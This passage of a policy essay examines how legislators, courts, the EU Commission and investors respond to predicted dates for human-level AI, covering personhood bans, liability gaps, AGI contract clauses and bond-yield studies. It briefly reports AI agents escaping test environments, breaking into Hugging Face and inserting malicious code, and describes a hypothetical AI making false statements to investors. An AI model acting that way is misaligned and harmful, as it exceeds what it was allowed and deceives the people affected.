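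The Missouri bill makes the owner or user responsible for any harm. That may work for a delivery robot, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot is also a user, so a rule in those words could hold responsible the person Maynard wants to protect. The bill would also require developers to build in safety mechanisms, which helps, but requiring precautions is different from requiring compensation when they fail.

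In the press accounts, none of the sponsors mentions a date when they expect a machine that could plausibly be a person. Maynard wanted to "get ahead of the game". Like the churches that issued statements on AI, these legislators seem to be reacting to what people already do with chatbots.

### Waiting for cases in England and Wales

The Law Commission took a more patient approach in its July 2025 discussion paper, trying to find out where the law most needed reform without proposing any. Its central concern was what it calls a liability gap, where an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable.

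AI has no legal personality, so a victim must find a person or company to sue and prove a case against them, which could leave a gap in liability. Autonomous systems can complicate every step of a negligence claim, the most common route. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and was careless, that they would have escaped harm "but for" the carelessness, and that harm of this kind was reasonably foreseeable.

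The Law Commission illustrates this with a household robot that cleans and does small repairs without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, tested it a huge number of times without an injury and followed every standard. While cleaning, it injures an infant, and nobody can work out why. The robot may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or it may have calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the infant could no longer make a mess.

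The makers could argue that they had no reason to foresee this, but the argument probably fails because the law doesn't require anyone to foresee exactly how an injury will happen. A robot that moves around a home with an infant could obviously hurt the infant somehow, even if the risk is tiny. But the family could still lose if the makers took every reasonable precaution, because negligence requires carelessness.

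If everyone knows that learning machines behave unpredictably, then perhaps every harm they cause is foreseeable, in the sense that people should expect surprises. A court that accepted this argument would make foreseeability almost useless as a limit on liability.

In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking the messages. The system learns that false statements sell more investments, and starts making them. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly make such statements to persuade someone to invest. The company's staff didn't know about the false statements, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness by showing that the company was aware the system might make them and unreasonably took the risk. It's therefore possible that nobody committed fraud, even though the investors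 lost their money to something that looks very much like it.

Long supply chains make it harder to find the right defendant. A hospital's diagnostic tool may use a general model from one developer, medical data prepared by another company and software from a third. The hospital can switch the tool off but had little say in how it works. The company that prepared the data may have contributed to the tool's mistakes without having any contact with patients. Courts have not yet settled what each company or hospital owes to a patient who receives the wrong diagnosis.

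The Law Commission does not claim that such gaps will be common, or that the law must close every one. People already suffer plenty of harm for which nobody is legally to blame.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, was more confident a year later. In its legal statement of July 2026, summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concludes that judges can largely deal with AI using contract, negligence and other existing law. Careless users will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers of task-specific tools will often owe a duty of care, while the makers of general-purpose models will be less exposed if someone else uses the model in an unforeseeable way. A professional might be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. The taskforce firmly rejects the idea that an AI system could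 itself be liable.

The two documents disagree less than they seem to, because the taskforce covered only private law and so did not address the prosecutor's problem in the investment example. Waiting is a poor way to deal with that problem because, although English judges can extend the law of negligence to a new kind of machine, they no longer create new crimes. Only Parliament can close a gap in the criminal law.

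The infant's family may also be able to claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which can make a producer liable for a defective product even if the producer wasn't careless. The taskforce thinks the Act normally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a cleaning robot. The family would still have to show that the robot was defective, and the producer could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Somebody who follows dangerous advice from a chatbot usually can't use the Act at all, so in this respect English law is better prepared for robots than for disembodied machines, which arrived first.

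The Law Commission is reviewing the Act and has promised a report with recommendations (*Product Liability Terms of Reference*, 2025). In January, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expected a public consultation in the second half of the year. After the report, the government would have to respond and find time for a bill in Parliament, so changing the Act would probably take several years.

Judges who wait for a case at least know what the machine did, whereas the European Parliament in 2017 was considering robots it could only imagine. The best-known precedent is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The judges decided that a producer could owe a duty of care to a consumer with whom it had no contract. Later courts applied this principle to cars and to products that nobody had thought of in 1932, so the judges did not need to predict how industry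 would develop to make a useful rule.

The drawback of relying on lawsuits is that somebody has to get hurt first, and then have the money and patience to sue. They may also need to prove why an opaque system did what it did. Until enough of them succeed, businesses don't know what they owe and insurers struggle to set premiums. European countries introduced product liability without fault only in the 1980s, about 50 years after Donoghue v Stevenson. A similar delay could be expensive if humanlike machines spread quickly.

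The Law Commission ended its paper with the "perhaps radical" option of giving some AI systems legal personality. This would create a defendant where none exists, and might encourage innovation by protecting developers from their systems' debts. It might also encourage the systems to behave safely, if they had something to lose. But developers might use them as "liability shields", and the systems would need a way to hold enough money to pay their victims.

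A legislature that chose this option would need a threshold for granting rights, so that simple software such as a spam filter didn't qualify. Scholars have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as tests. The legislature would also have to decide whether the systems had owners, as companies have shareholders, and whether to limit the owners' losses. Judges would need a standard of care for machines that were better than human professionals at some things and worse at others.

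The Law Commission doubted that any existing system was advanced enough to qualify, but it thought the subject might be worth discussing now in case such systems arrive in the near future. Its discussion paper names no year, and "the near future" is about as specific as it gets. Producing a discussion paper takes so few resources that a predicted date is hardly needed to justify it.

### The AGI clause

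Some lawyers have tried to avoid guessing dates by tying a rule to an event. The best-known example is in the private contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology. According to OpenAI's public description, these rights covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when the company had reached it. The contracts used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, with its test of "most economically valuable work".

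In theory, this arrangement handled uncertainty well because neither side had to accept the other's timeline for AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights until AGI arrived, whether that took five years or 50, and OpenAI would then be free to control an extremely powerful technology without owing it to an investor.

OpenAI's board had to decide whether AGI had arrived, and OpenAI stood to gain from deciding that it had. Microsoft had an equally strong interest in disagreeing. The phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves a lot of room for argument, since nobody has tested a machine in most jobs. Press reports in December 2024 described a later agreement between the companies that instead defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Profits are easier to check than a machine's performance across the whole labour market. But a company might make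 $100 billion from fairly limited products, or lose money for years on a brilliant machine.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies may have renegotiated these terms since.

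The panel removes much of the conflict of interest, but it can't remove the disagreement over what AGI is. A panel that included both Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus, who disagreed about GPT-6 Astra, would struggle to reach a verdict. The companies also made much less depend on the verdict and added calendar dates to a contract that originally had none. That was sensible, because people don't have to argue about whether a date has arrived.

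### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

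The two halves of the definition are joined by "or", so a system that met either one would be illegal. Exceeding human cognitive ability could mean beating the average person at most intellectual tasks, or beating the best expert at every one of them. On the easier reading, the ban would come close to covering existing products if Chen and colleagues are right that language models are already generally intelligent. On the stricter reading, a system could be extremely dangerous long before it qualified. The half about destroying humanity covers that case, and it focuses on what worries people about superintelligence rather than on a comparison with human minds.

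It is also much harder to test. An investigator can give a model an exam, but can't let it try to disempower humanity to find out whether it can. A ban also has to prevent the event it describes, whereas the AGI clause was meant to apply afterward. A developer who risks prison needs to know before training a model whether the result will be illegal, but developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.

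The temporary pause partly answers this objection. It would apply to the most advanced systems straight away, so nobody would have to recognise superintelligence in time to stop it. It would end when the department published its rules, which is much easier to recognise than the arrival of a superintelligence. However, if the department never finished its rules, the pause would become permanent.

Employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who expects the present course to end in catastrophe. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Even so, it shows that politicians can legislate about superintelligence without first agreeing when it will come. Someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both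 vote for the bill, although the second might reasonably ask why the pause has to start now.

### Should legislators rule out personhood now?

There is a respectable case for barring AI personhood early. No company's business depends on it yet, so legislators can decide without much lobbying. That could change if developers came to see electronic persons as a cheap way to limit their losses. Some people already hesitate to hurt a chatbot they don't think can suffer, and voters who grew up with AI companions might press for rights that the evidence didn't justify. A mistaken grant of personhood would be messy to undo, because by then the machines would own property and owe people money.

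A ban on legal personhood for machines changes very little today. No American state needs a statute to stop a chatbot from owning property. In practice, a ban would prevent future judges and officials from recognising a machine as a person, even if they had good evidence that it was one. A legislature can pass a one-sentence rule like Idaho's in a single session, so a state that waited until personhood became a live issue would probably still have time to act. Reforming product liability takes much longer, which is a better reason to start early than anything in the personhood bills.

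The argument that a ban settles the question before the facts are known applies most strongly to the Missouri bill, which would declare machines nonsentient. A legislature can decide that no machine may own property, because the law created ownership, but it can't make a machine nonsentient by voting. If future systems did have feelings, the declaration would be false and would hinder anyone who wanted to protect them.

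A plain ban on personhood does less damage, because the law can protect things that aren't persons. Utah denies personhood to animals and still punishes cruelty to them. A legislature could likewise forbid cruelty to sentient machines, if there ever are any, without letting them sign contracts or sit on boards. This won't satisfy people who think a sentient machine should be able to bring its own case to court.

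Some legal scholars have pointed out that refusing to grant machines personhood is also a choice about how to design the law. In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (2020), Papakonstantinou and de Hert argued that the European Parliament was wrong to refuse it that year, and asked when adapting existing law is better than writing new law. So far, adapting existing law looks adequate for compensation. Victims need a defendant who can pay, and existing companies and their insurers are much easier to find than a robot with its own assets.

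The sponsors could get most of what they want from a narrower rule that keeps only the part of the Kentucky proposal that stops people from using AI to avoid liability. A defendant could try that now, so the rule would be just as useful if no humanlike machine ever arrived. It would also leave the question of sentience to people who may one day have a way to answer it. If legislators still want to bar AI personhood, they could require their successors to review the ban after a fixed number of years, which would take almost no effort now.

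## How do governments use predicted dates?

The American legislators who barred AI from legal personhood did not say when a machine might deserve it. By contrast, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025 that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026, a year that is now nearly over. Governments rarely explain where such dates come from, but campaigners got the Commission to disclose its sources.

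### One sentence in a budget speech

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. Officials designed the current one in 2019 and 2020. Von der Leyen wanted the next one, for 2028 to 2034, to be easier to change. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that the budget had 90 per cent of its money allocated from the start, and that its flexible parts came to less than 4 per cent.

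Her first example of why a rigid budget is a problem was AI. When the current budget was negotiated, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected this "already next year". Her second example was storms, floods and heatwaves.

She was, a little oddly, using a forecast to show that forecasts can't be trusted. If the old date was wrong by 24 years, the new one could be badly wrong too, and she said that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. That conclusion doesn't depend on 2026 being right, and her case for flexible funding would have been at least as strong if she had said that respectable estimates ran from 2026 into the next century.

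The jump from 2050 to 2026 may also look larger than it was. AI Impacts' surveys of researchers at the time gave medians of around 2060, fairly close to the 2050 date. If that date came from a survey of this kind, von der Leyen was comparing researchers' predictions with those of company heads, who tend to give earlier dates, and part of the 24-year difference comes from the change of source.

### Where the date came from

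The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used freedom of information rules to ask the Commission for its evidence. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied the quotations behind the sentence, which came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three run companies that sell AI or the chips it needs.

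On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. The letter had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later.

The signatories made two separate complaints. The first was that the Commission had repeated the three men's claims without independent scientific checks. They call those claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (letter passage copied in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). The second was that the claim was false. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* summarises the signatories as saying that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning.

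The complaint about sourcing is strong. The Commission regulates these companies and buys AI systems, so it has more reason than most to check what the industry tells it. Better evidence was available for free. The median dates from Metaculus and AI Impacts were both years after 2026, although Metaculus users gave roughly a one in four chance of arrival by late 2026. An official could have learned in an afternoon that 2026 was a serious possibility but a poor central estimate. The speech would have worked just as well with a defensible line such as "Some forecasters think it could happen as soon as next year."

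A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and reports that plans should cover different scenarios. This reply is sensible and fits the rest of the speech. But von der Leyen did say "we expect", so the denial holds only if approaching human reasoning is different from reaching it.

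People who reported the sentence often missed that difference. MLex wrote that she claimed AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, and Combs describes the sentence as a statement about superintelligence, a much higher level of ability that she never mentioned.

### Did the date change the budget?

In July 2025, two months after the speech, the Commission asked for the flexibility that the AI example was supposed to justify. It proposed a budget of about €2 trillion that cuts the number of spending programmes from 52 to 16 and leaves some of the money unallocated. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, von der Leyen called the budget more flexible than earlier ones.

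The Commission had plenty of other reasons for the change, though, and would very probably have proposed much the same thing without any influence from Sam Altman. Euronews (2025) reports that officials presented the change as a response to years of crises, including sabotage of infrastructure and Donald Trump's tariffs. Von der Leyen had already needed to ask national leaders for extra money halfway through her first term.

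The timing supports this, because the new budget starts in 2028, at least a year after the predicted arrival. Officials who really expected machines to reason like people in 2026, and thought this called for public money, would have looked for it in the existing budget. Von der Leyen attached no sum to the date. She announced a European Competitiveness Fund that would invest in AI, but also in space, defence, biotechnology and clean technology. According to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, the budget was still being negotiated at the end of November 2026, so the fund had no agreed budget line that a predicted date could change.

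The letter's supporters think predictions like this one cost money. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, cite the Commission's in-house generative AI project, which will cost about €7 million over three years. The project relies on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. They also cite the EU's wish to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

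These costs are real, but they are hard to blame on the predicted date. The Commission made those cloud payments before the speech, and an office that buys a chatbot to summarise documents doesn't need it to reason like a person. Shrishak and Birhane's better example is the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". This expectation about AGI appears in a policy document instead of a speech, but it has no year attached, and a government could want more computing power simply because companies are short of it now.

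The date therefore justified a decision the Commission was going to make anyway, so the sourcing is less harmful than the letter suggests. But a president who repeats a sales pitch to support a harmless proposal may well do the same for an expensive one.

### Was the forecast right?

Whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026 depends on what the phrase means, and von der Leyen didn't say. Here are four possible meanings, with results that bear on each:

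| Meaning | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Solving hard problems whose answers can be checked | Full marks for GPT-5 in mathematics on the Hendrycks scale; gold medals in academic olympiads | Success on set problems may not carry over to ordinary work |
| Doing long pieces of work reliably | Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks | Its horizon was only about three hours at 80 per cent success |
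| Learning from experience as people do | Little | GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories |
| Understanding, in the sense that involves an inner life | Fluent conversation | No accepted test, and many people deny that any result could count |

The forecast came true on the first meaning, arguably early, since OpenAI released GPT-5 less than three months after the speech. Results are mixed on the second, which is closer to what an employer would care about. Even at Anthropic, by the company's own count, people were still closely involved in nearly three-quarters of research and development in August 2026. On the third meaning, GPT-5's score is over a year old, and newer models may do better.

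So "approach" is fair, but specialists still dispute "reach". The signatories who called the statement inaccurate in November 2025 were too confident. The claim that no data supported such predictions was also too strong, because METR had already measured rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI could complete. That trend was evidence, though it fell well short of proving that human-level reasoning was a year away.

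Von der Leyen doesn't deserve much credit for her prediction either, because "approach human reasoning" specifies no test or level of performance, unlike Turing's 1950 forecast. A defender could have called it correct after almost any year of progress. Her sourcing would still be poor even if the prediction came true, just as buying shares on a tip from the company's chairman is poor research even if the shares go up.

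### A committee that thought it was too soon

In October 2016 the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee considered the same technology and decided in its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, that it was too early for general rules. The committee opened its inquiry after it asked for a short statement of the evidence behind government AI policy and the government couldn't produce one. The MPs took 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

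They noted that people disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all, and they didn't pick a date. They thought some of the more transformational effects might be decades away, but pointed out that driverless cars and computers that help with cancer prognosis had already arrived. They wrote that policymakers usually examine a new technology too late to have much influence on it, and hoped their own inquiry was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

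Witnesses disagreed about how soon to regulate. The trade body techUK warned that rules at this stage could stifle innovation, and a robotics expert wanted to wait until people knew more about the problems. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, reported that researchers and companies were asking for a legal framework so that they could plan. The Law Society warned that leaving the law to develop through court cases would be expensive and stressful.

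The committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field" but vital to begin careful scrutiny at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to work out principles and advise the government on any rules needed. It was much less patient about education, where it wanted schools and training flexible enough for lifelong learning and criticised the government for still not having published its digital strategy.

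This is a reasonable way to use a vague timeline. Changing an education system takes many years, so it makes sense to start before anyone knows which jobs machines will do. Detailed rules can wait, because rules written in 2016 might have suited Go programs and self-driving cars but missed chatbots. The European Parliament made roughly that mistake four months later, when it defined smart robots as having physical bodies.

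The committee's MPs asked for continuous monitoring but did not name a development that would show it was time for rules. This weakens their advice, because a government that dislikes regulation can keep saying "too soon" every year, and it will find some experts who agree each time.

### Europe after the incidents of 2026

By September 2026 von der Leyen could cite an actual event, which was stronger evidence than a forecast. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR later reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

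In her annual State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen cited agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, report that she also relied on company heads again. She said that they "tell us that it is time to slow down" on self-improving models, and that if the people developing the technology were clear, Europe should be too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to help build the means to slow development.

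Ursula von der Leyen proposed bringing the leading laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", meaning control how fast the most advanced models improve (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, 2026). She also promised closer work on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, including testing models and giving early warning of danger (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

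Some objections were familiar. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that the speech copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". The sourcing was better this time, because anyone could check the incidents without taking a chief executive's word for them. A company that calls for a slowdown also seems to be arguing against its own interests, although a leading company may gain from rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute liked the speech's directness about risk but thought it lacked clear red lines and didn't say what Europe would do if no one could show that people controlled a system.

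One way to tell whether a decision rests on a forecast is to ask whether it would still make sense if the forecast were wrong by 20 years. Testing models and sharing warnings would still make sense, because models that break into other people's computers already exist. But the value of slowing down self-improving models depends heavily on how soon they could become dangerous, so that part of the speech rests on a fairly urgent prediction.

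Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, delivered his plan on 30 November 2026, although it was not due until March 2027. Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026) gives the speed of progress as the reason. The plan proposes ten initiatives with goals for 2030 and first steps within 12 months. One aim is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent. The headline of Gaveas's *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (2026) describes the next 12 to 18 months as critical.

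This is the clearest case here of a government body moving faster because of AI's pace, but the only change was that a report's deadline moved up by about four months. The Commission still has to assess the recommendations, and it will take stock in March 2027, when the report was originally due. It was also reacting to progress that people had already observed. That progress was enough to suggest that a plan written for March might be out of date by then, without any prediction of when a machine would match a human worker.

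Other governments' decisions pushed in the same direction. The United States restricted foreign access to the most advanced models in June 2026, and in October China proposed export controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In September von der Leyen had said that Europe could get the greatest value from frontier AI without developing it itself. Ten weeks later she said that Europe had to be able to create such technology, since otherwise its progress would be "at the mercy of others" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). According to Snabe's plan, developers in Europe, including Britain, had produced two notable models in the previous year, compared with 59 from American developers and 35 from Chinese developers.

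At a summit in Dublin on 13 November, European leaders met Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has called for a ban on the reckless development of superintelligence. They discussed how to build up a European AI industry and develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

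### Washington and Beijing

American politicians began using the word "superintelligence" in official titles in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

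The accord has a futuristic title, but its measures would be familiar to a bank's compliance department. All of them could be useful for models the companies already run, and none depends on when superintelligence arrives. That may be partly why they appeal to a president who has resisted calls for more oversight. The companies signed eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, in the same month that Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, so it is hard to say whether the incident or the warnings contributed more to the accord. Since nobody can enforce it in court, its effect depends on whether the companies keep their word when an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix.

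The agreement between the United States and China is easier to connect to events. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American government announced it on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The channel is meant for things that have already gone wrong, such as an agent that escapes from one country and attacks computers in the other.

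The Chinese government's statement uses a plainer name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments don't need to agree on whether superintelligence is near, or even on a name for the talks, before one reports an accident to the other.

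## Do investors and employers act on predicted dates, and can that change the dates?

Investors can lose a great deal of money by acting on a wrong date, whereas Ursula von der Leyen risked nothing by naming 2026 in a budget speech. Economists have therefore studied market prices for signs of what investors believe. Bond prices seem to move when companies release new AI models, but usually in the opposite direction from what the simplest theory predicts. AI companies and their suppliers are spending enormous sums, but they could justify this spending without expecting AGI. Few employers have publicly tied a decision to a predicted date.

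Acting on a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Investors who are promised AGI can provide the money needed to build it, but people can also decide to slow down if they are warned that it is close.

### Why an early arrival should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make the best-known argument about markets in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They consider AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, either by making the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year or by killing everyone. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, because they think they will soon be rich or will not live to spend the money. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings, which raises the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation).

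The standard formula for the real interest rate is r = ρ + γg, where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their consumption, and γ measures how much they dislike unequal consumption over time. If γ is 1, a person who becomes 10 per cent richer values an extra pound about 10 per cent less.

Suppose the interest rate is ρ + γg, where ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth they expect, and γ measures how quickly an extra pound becomes less useful as people get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, the interest rate is 3 per cent when people expect growth of 2 per cent, and 11 per cent when they expect 10 per cent. Faster expected growth raises the rate because a lender gives up a pound now and gets it back when everyone is much better off and it is less useful. If γ is 2, the two rates are 5 and 21 per cent. Each percentage point of yearly extinction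 risk also adds about one point to the rate.

A long-term bond covers years before and after the predicted arrival, so its yield should depend on the timeline. Take a 30-year bond, with ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, and suppose that AI might raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent in ten years' time:

| What investors believe | Real yield on the bond |
|---|---|
| AI will not raise growth | 3.0% |
| 20% chance that it will in ten years | 3.6% |
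| 50% chance | 4.7% |
| Certainty | 8.3% |

The yield rises slowly at first because investors value the bond mainly as money they would have if AI disappointed, when they would need it more. Even a 20 per cent chance of growth jumping to 30 per cent would lift the yield only to about 3.7 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of extinction in ten years would have the same effect.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The table suggests that low rates are good evidence against investors being nearly certain of early arrival, but much weaker evidence against their thinking it quite possible, which is roughly the view of many serious forecasters.

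The theory also holds only if growth raises interest rates in practice, which economists have disputed. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, which show real rates directly. They also calculated real rates from ordinary bonds in 89 countries, using professional forecasters' expectations of inflation. In both sets of data, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. But the four inflation-linked bond markets are only a few decades old, and none of those countries has had growth close to 30 per cent, so applying the result to AGI is a long extrapolation.

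Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (January 2025) objected that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. The kind of growth could well matter. If AI mostly makes existing goods cheaper, an extra pound will be worth less to people who already have plenty. If it mostly creates new things, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, people might save hard now to afford them.

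### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Interest rates also depend on central banks, wars and government borrowing, so their level is weak evidence about AI. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi therefore looked at how rates change around the release of new models, when investors learn something about the pace of progress on a known day.

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) first examined AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on American government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around a release. Under a simple theory, this means investors had become less hopeful about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. Bond prices can't separate the two explanations, because people wouldn't need savings after extinction or in a world of unlimited plenty.

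The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The economists also checked whether each release had moved Metaculus's median predicted date for general AI. Yields fell mainly around releases that moved the date earlier, and only those falls were statistically significant.

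Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models and found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the predicted date earlier and those that moved it later. This study is the most direct evidence that investors respond to the same news that changes predicted dates, but it doesn't show that any investor looked at Metaculus, and the result may be fragile.

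Björkegren found a different pattern. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. They rose by about as much around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. Since the two kinds of model use similar technology, investors may care about who will profit from AI as well as when it will arrive. Or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren stresses that there is still little data.

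He also noticed that the original falls in yields were hard to believe because they were so large. Together, the 2023 and 2024 releases would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average was around 4.25 per cent. On the simple theory, that could mean investors had cut their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited plenty by 3 percentage points. They would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3 per cent a year, or about 60 per cent over 30 years, and very few bond traders can have thought the chance was that high.

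Economists have proposed several reasons why good news about AI might lower yields:

- AI may enrich people who own shares, while the households whose saving determines bond prices expect to fall behind. A model by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has growth rising from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
- The gains may go to wealthy families who save most of what they earn, and who then buy more bonds.
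- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make American government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which the economist Howard Kung co-wrote, doubts that falling yields have to be bad news for AI optimists.

At least one large investor takes the possibility seriously. PIMCO, which manages bond funds, thinks AI could lower interest rates over the medium term even if it raises growth in the long run. (A company that sells bond funds has some reason to like a theory in which bonds do well.)

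These explanations weaken the original argument considerably, because if expecting AGI can push interest rates up or down, nobody can infer an arrival date from them without first knowing which effect is stronger. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in rates.

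### Does spending on data centres reveal a belief in AGI?

Companies' spending seems to reflect much more confidence. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The figures below are worldwide totals from June 2026. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts, and the 2027 figure is the economists' estimate.

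| Year | Capital spending | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports an analyst's finding that American companies would have been cutting their spending on equipment if they had not been spending on AI.

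Wachter and Wachter estimated that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7 times for this spending to break even. That is a very large improvement, but a company could achieve it by selling a great many coding assistants, without building a machine that can do most intellectual work.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* identifies the central assumption, which is that AI firms are right about their own prospects. Railway companies in the 1840s also invested as if they expected enormous profits, and many of their shareholders lost their money.

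Even an executive who doubts that AGI is near might approve spending on data centres. If a company sees a 15 per cent chance of a rival using AGI to take a business worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is $150 billion, so spending $100 billion to prevent that loss is worthwhile. The company can also rent out its data centres for ordinary computing if AGI doesn't come. Some customers have already made commitments, and Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on those by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips.

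The totals also include warehouses, offices and older kinds of cloud computing. For convenience, Wachter and Wachter treat the whole 2022 figure as AI investment, and they say the required boom would be larger if some of that money went to other things.

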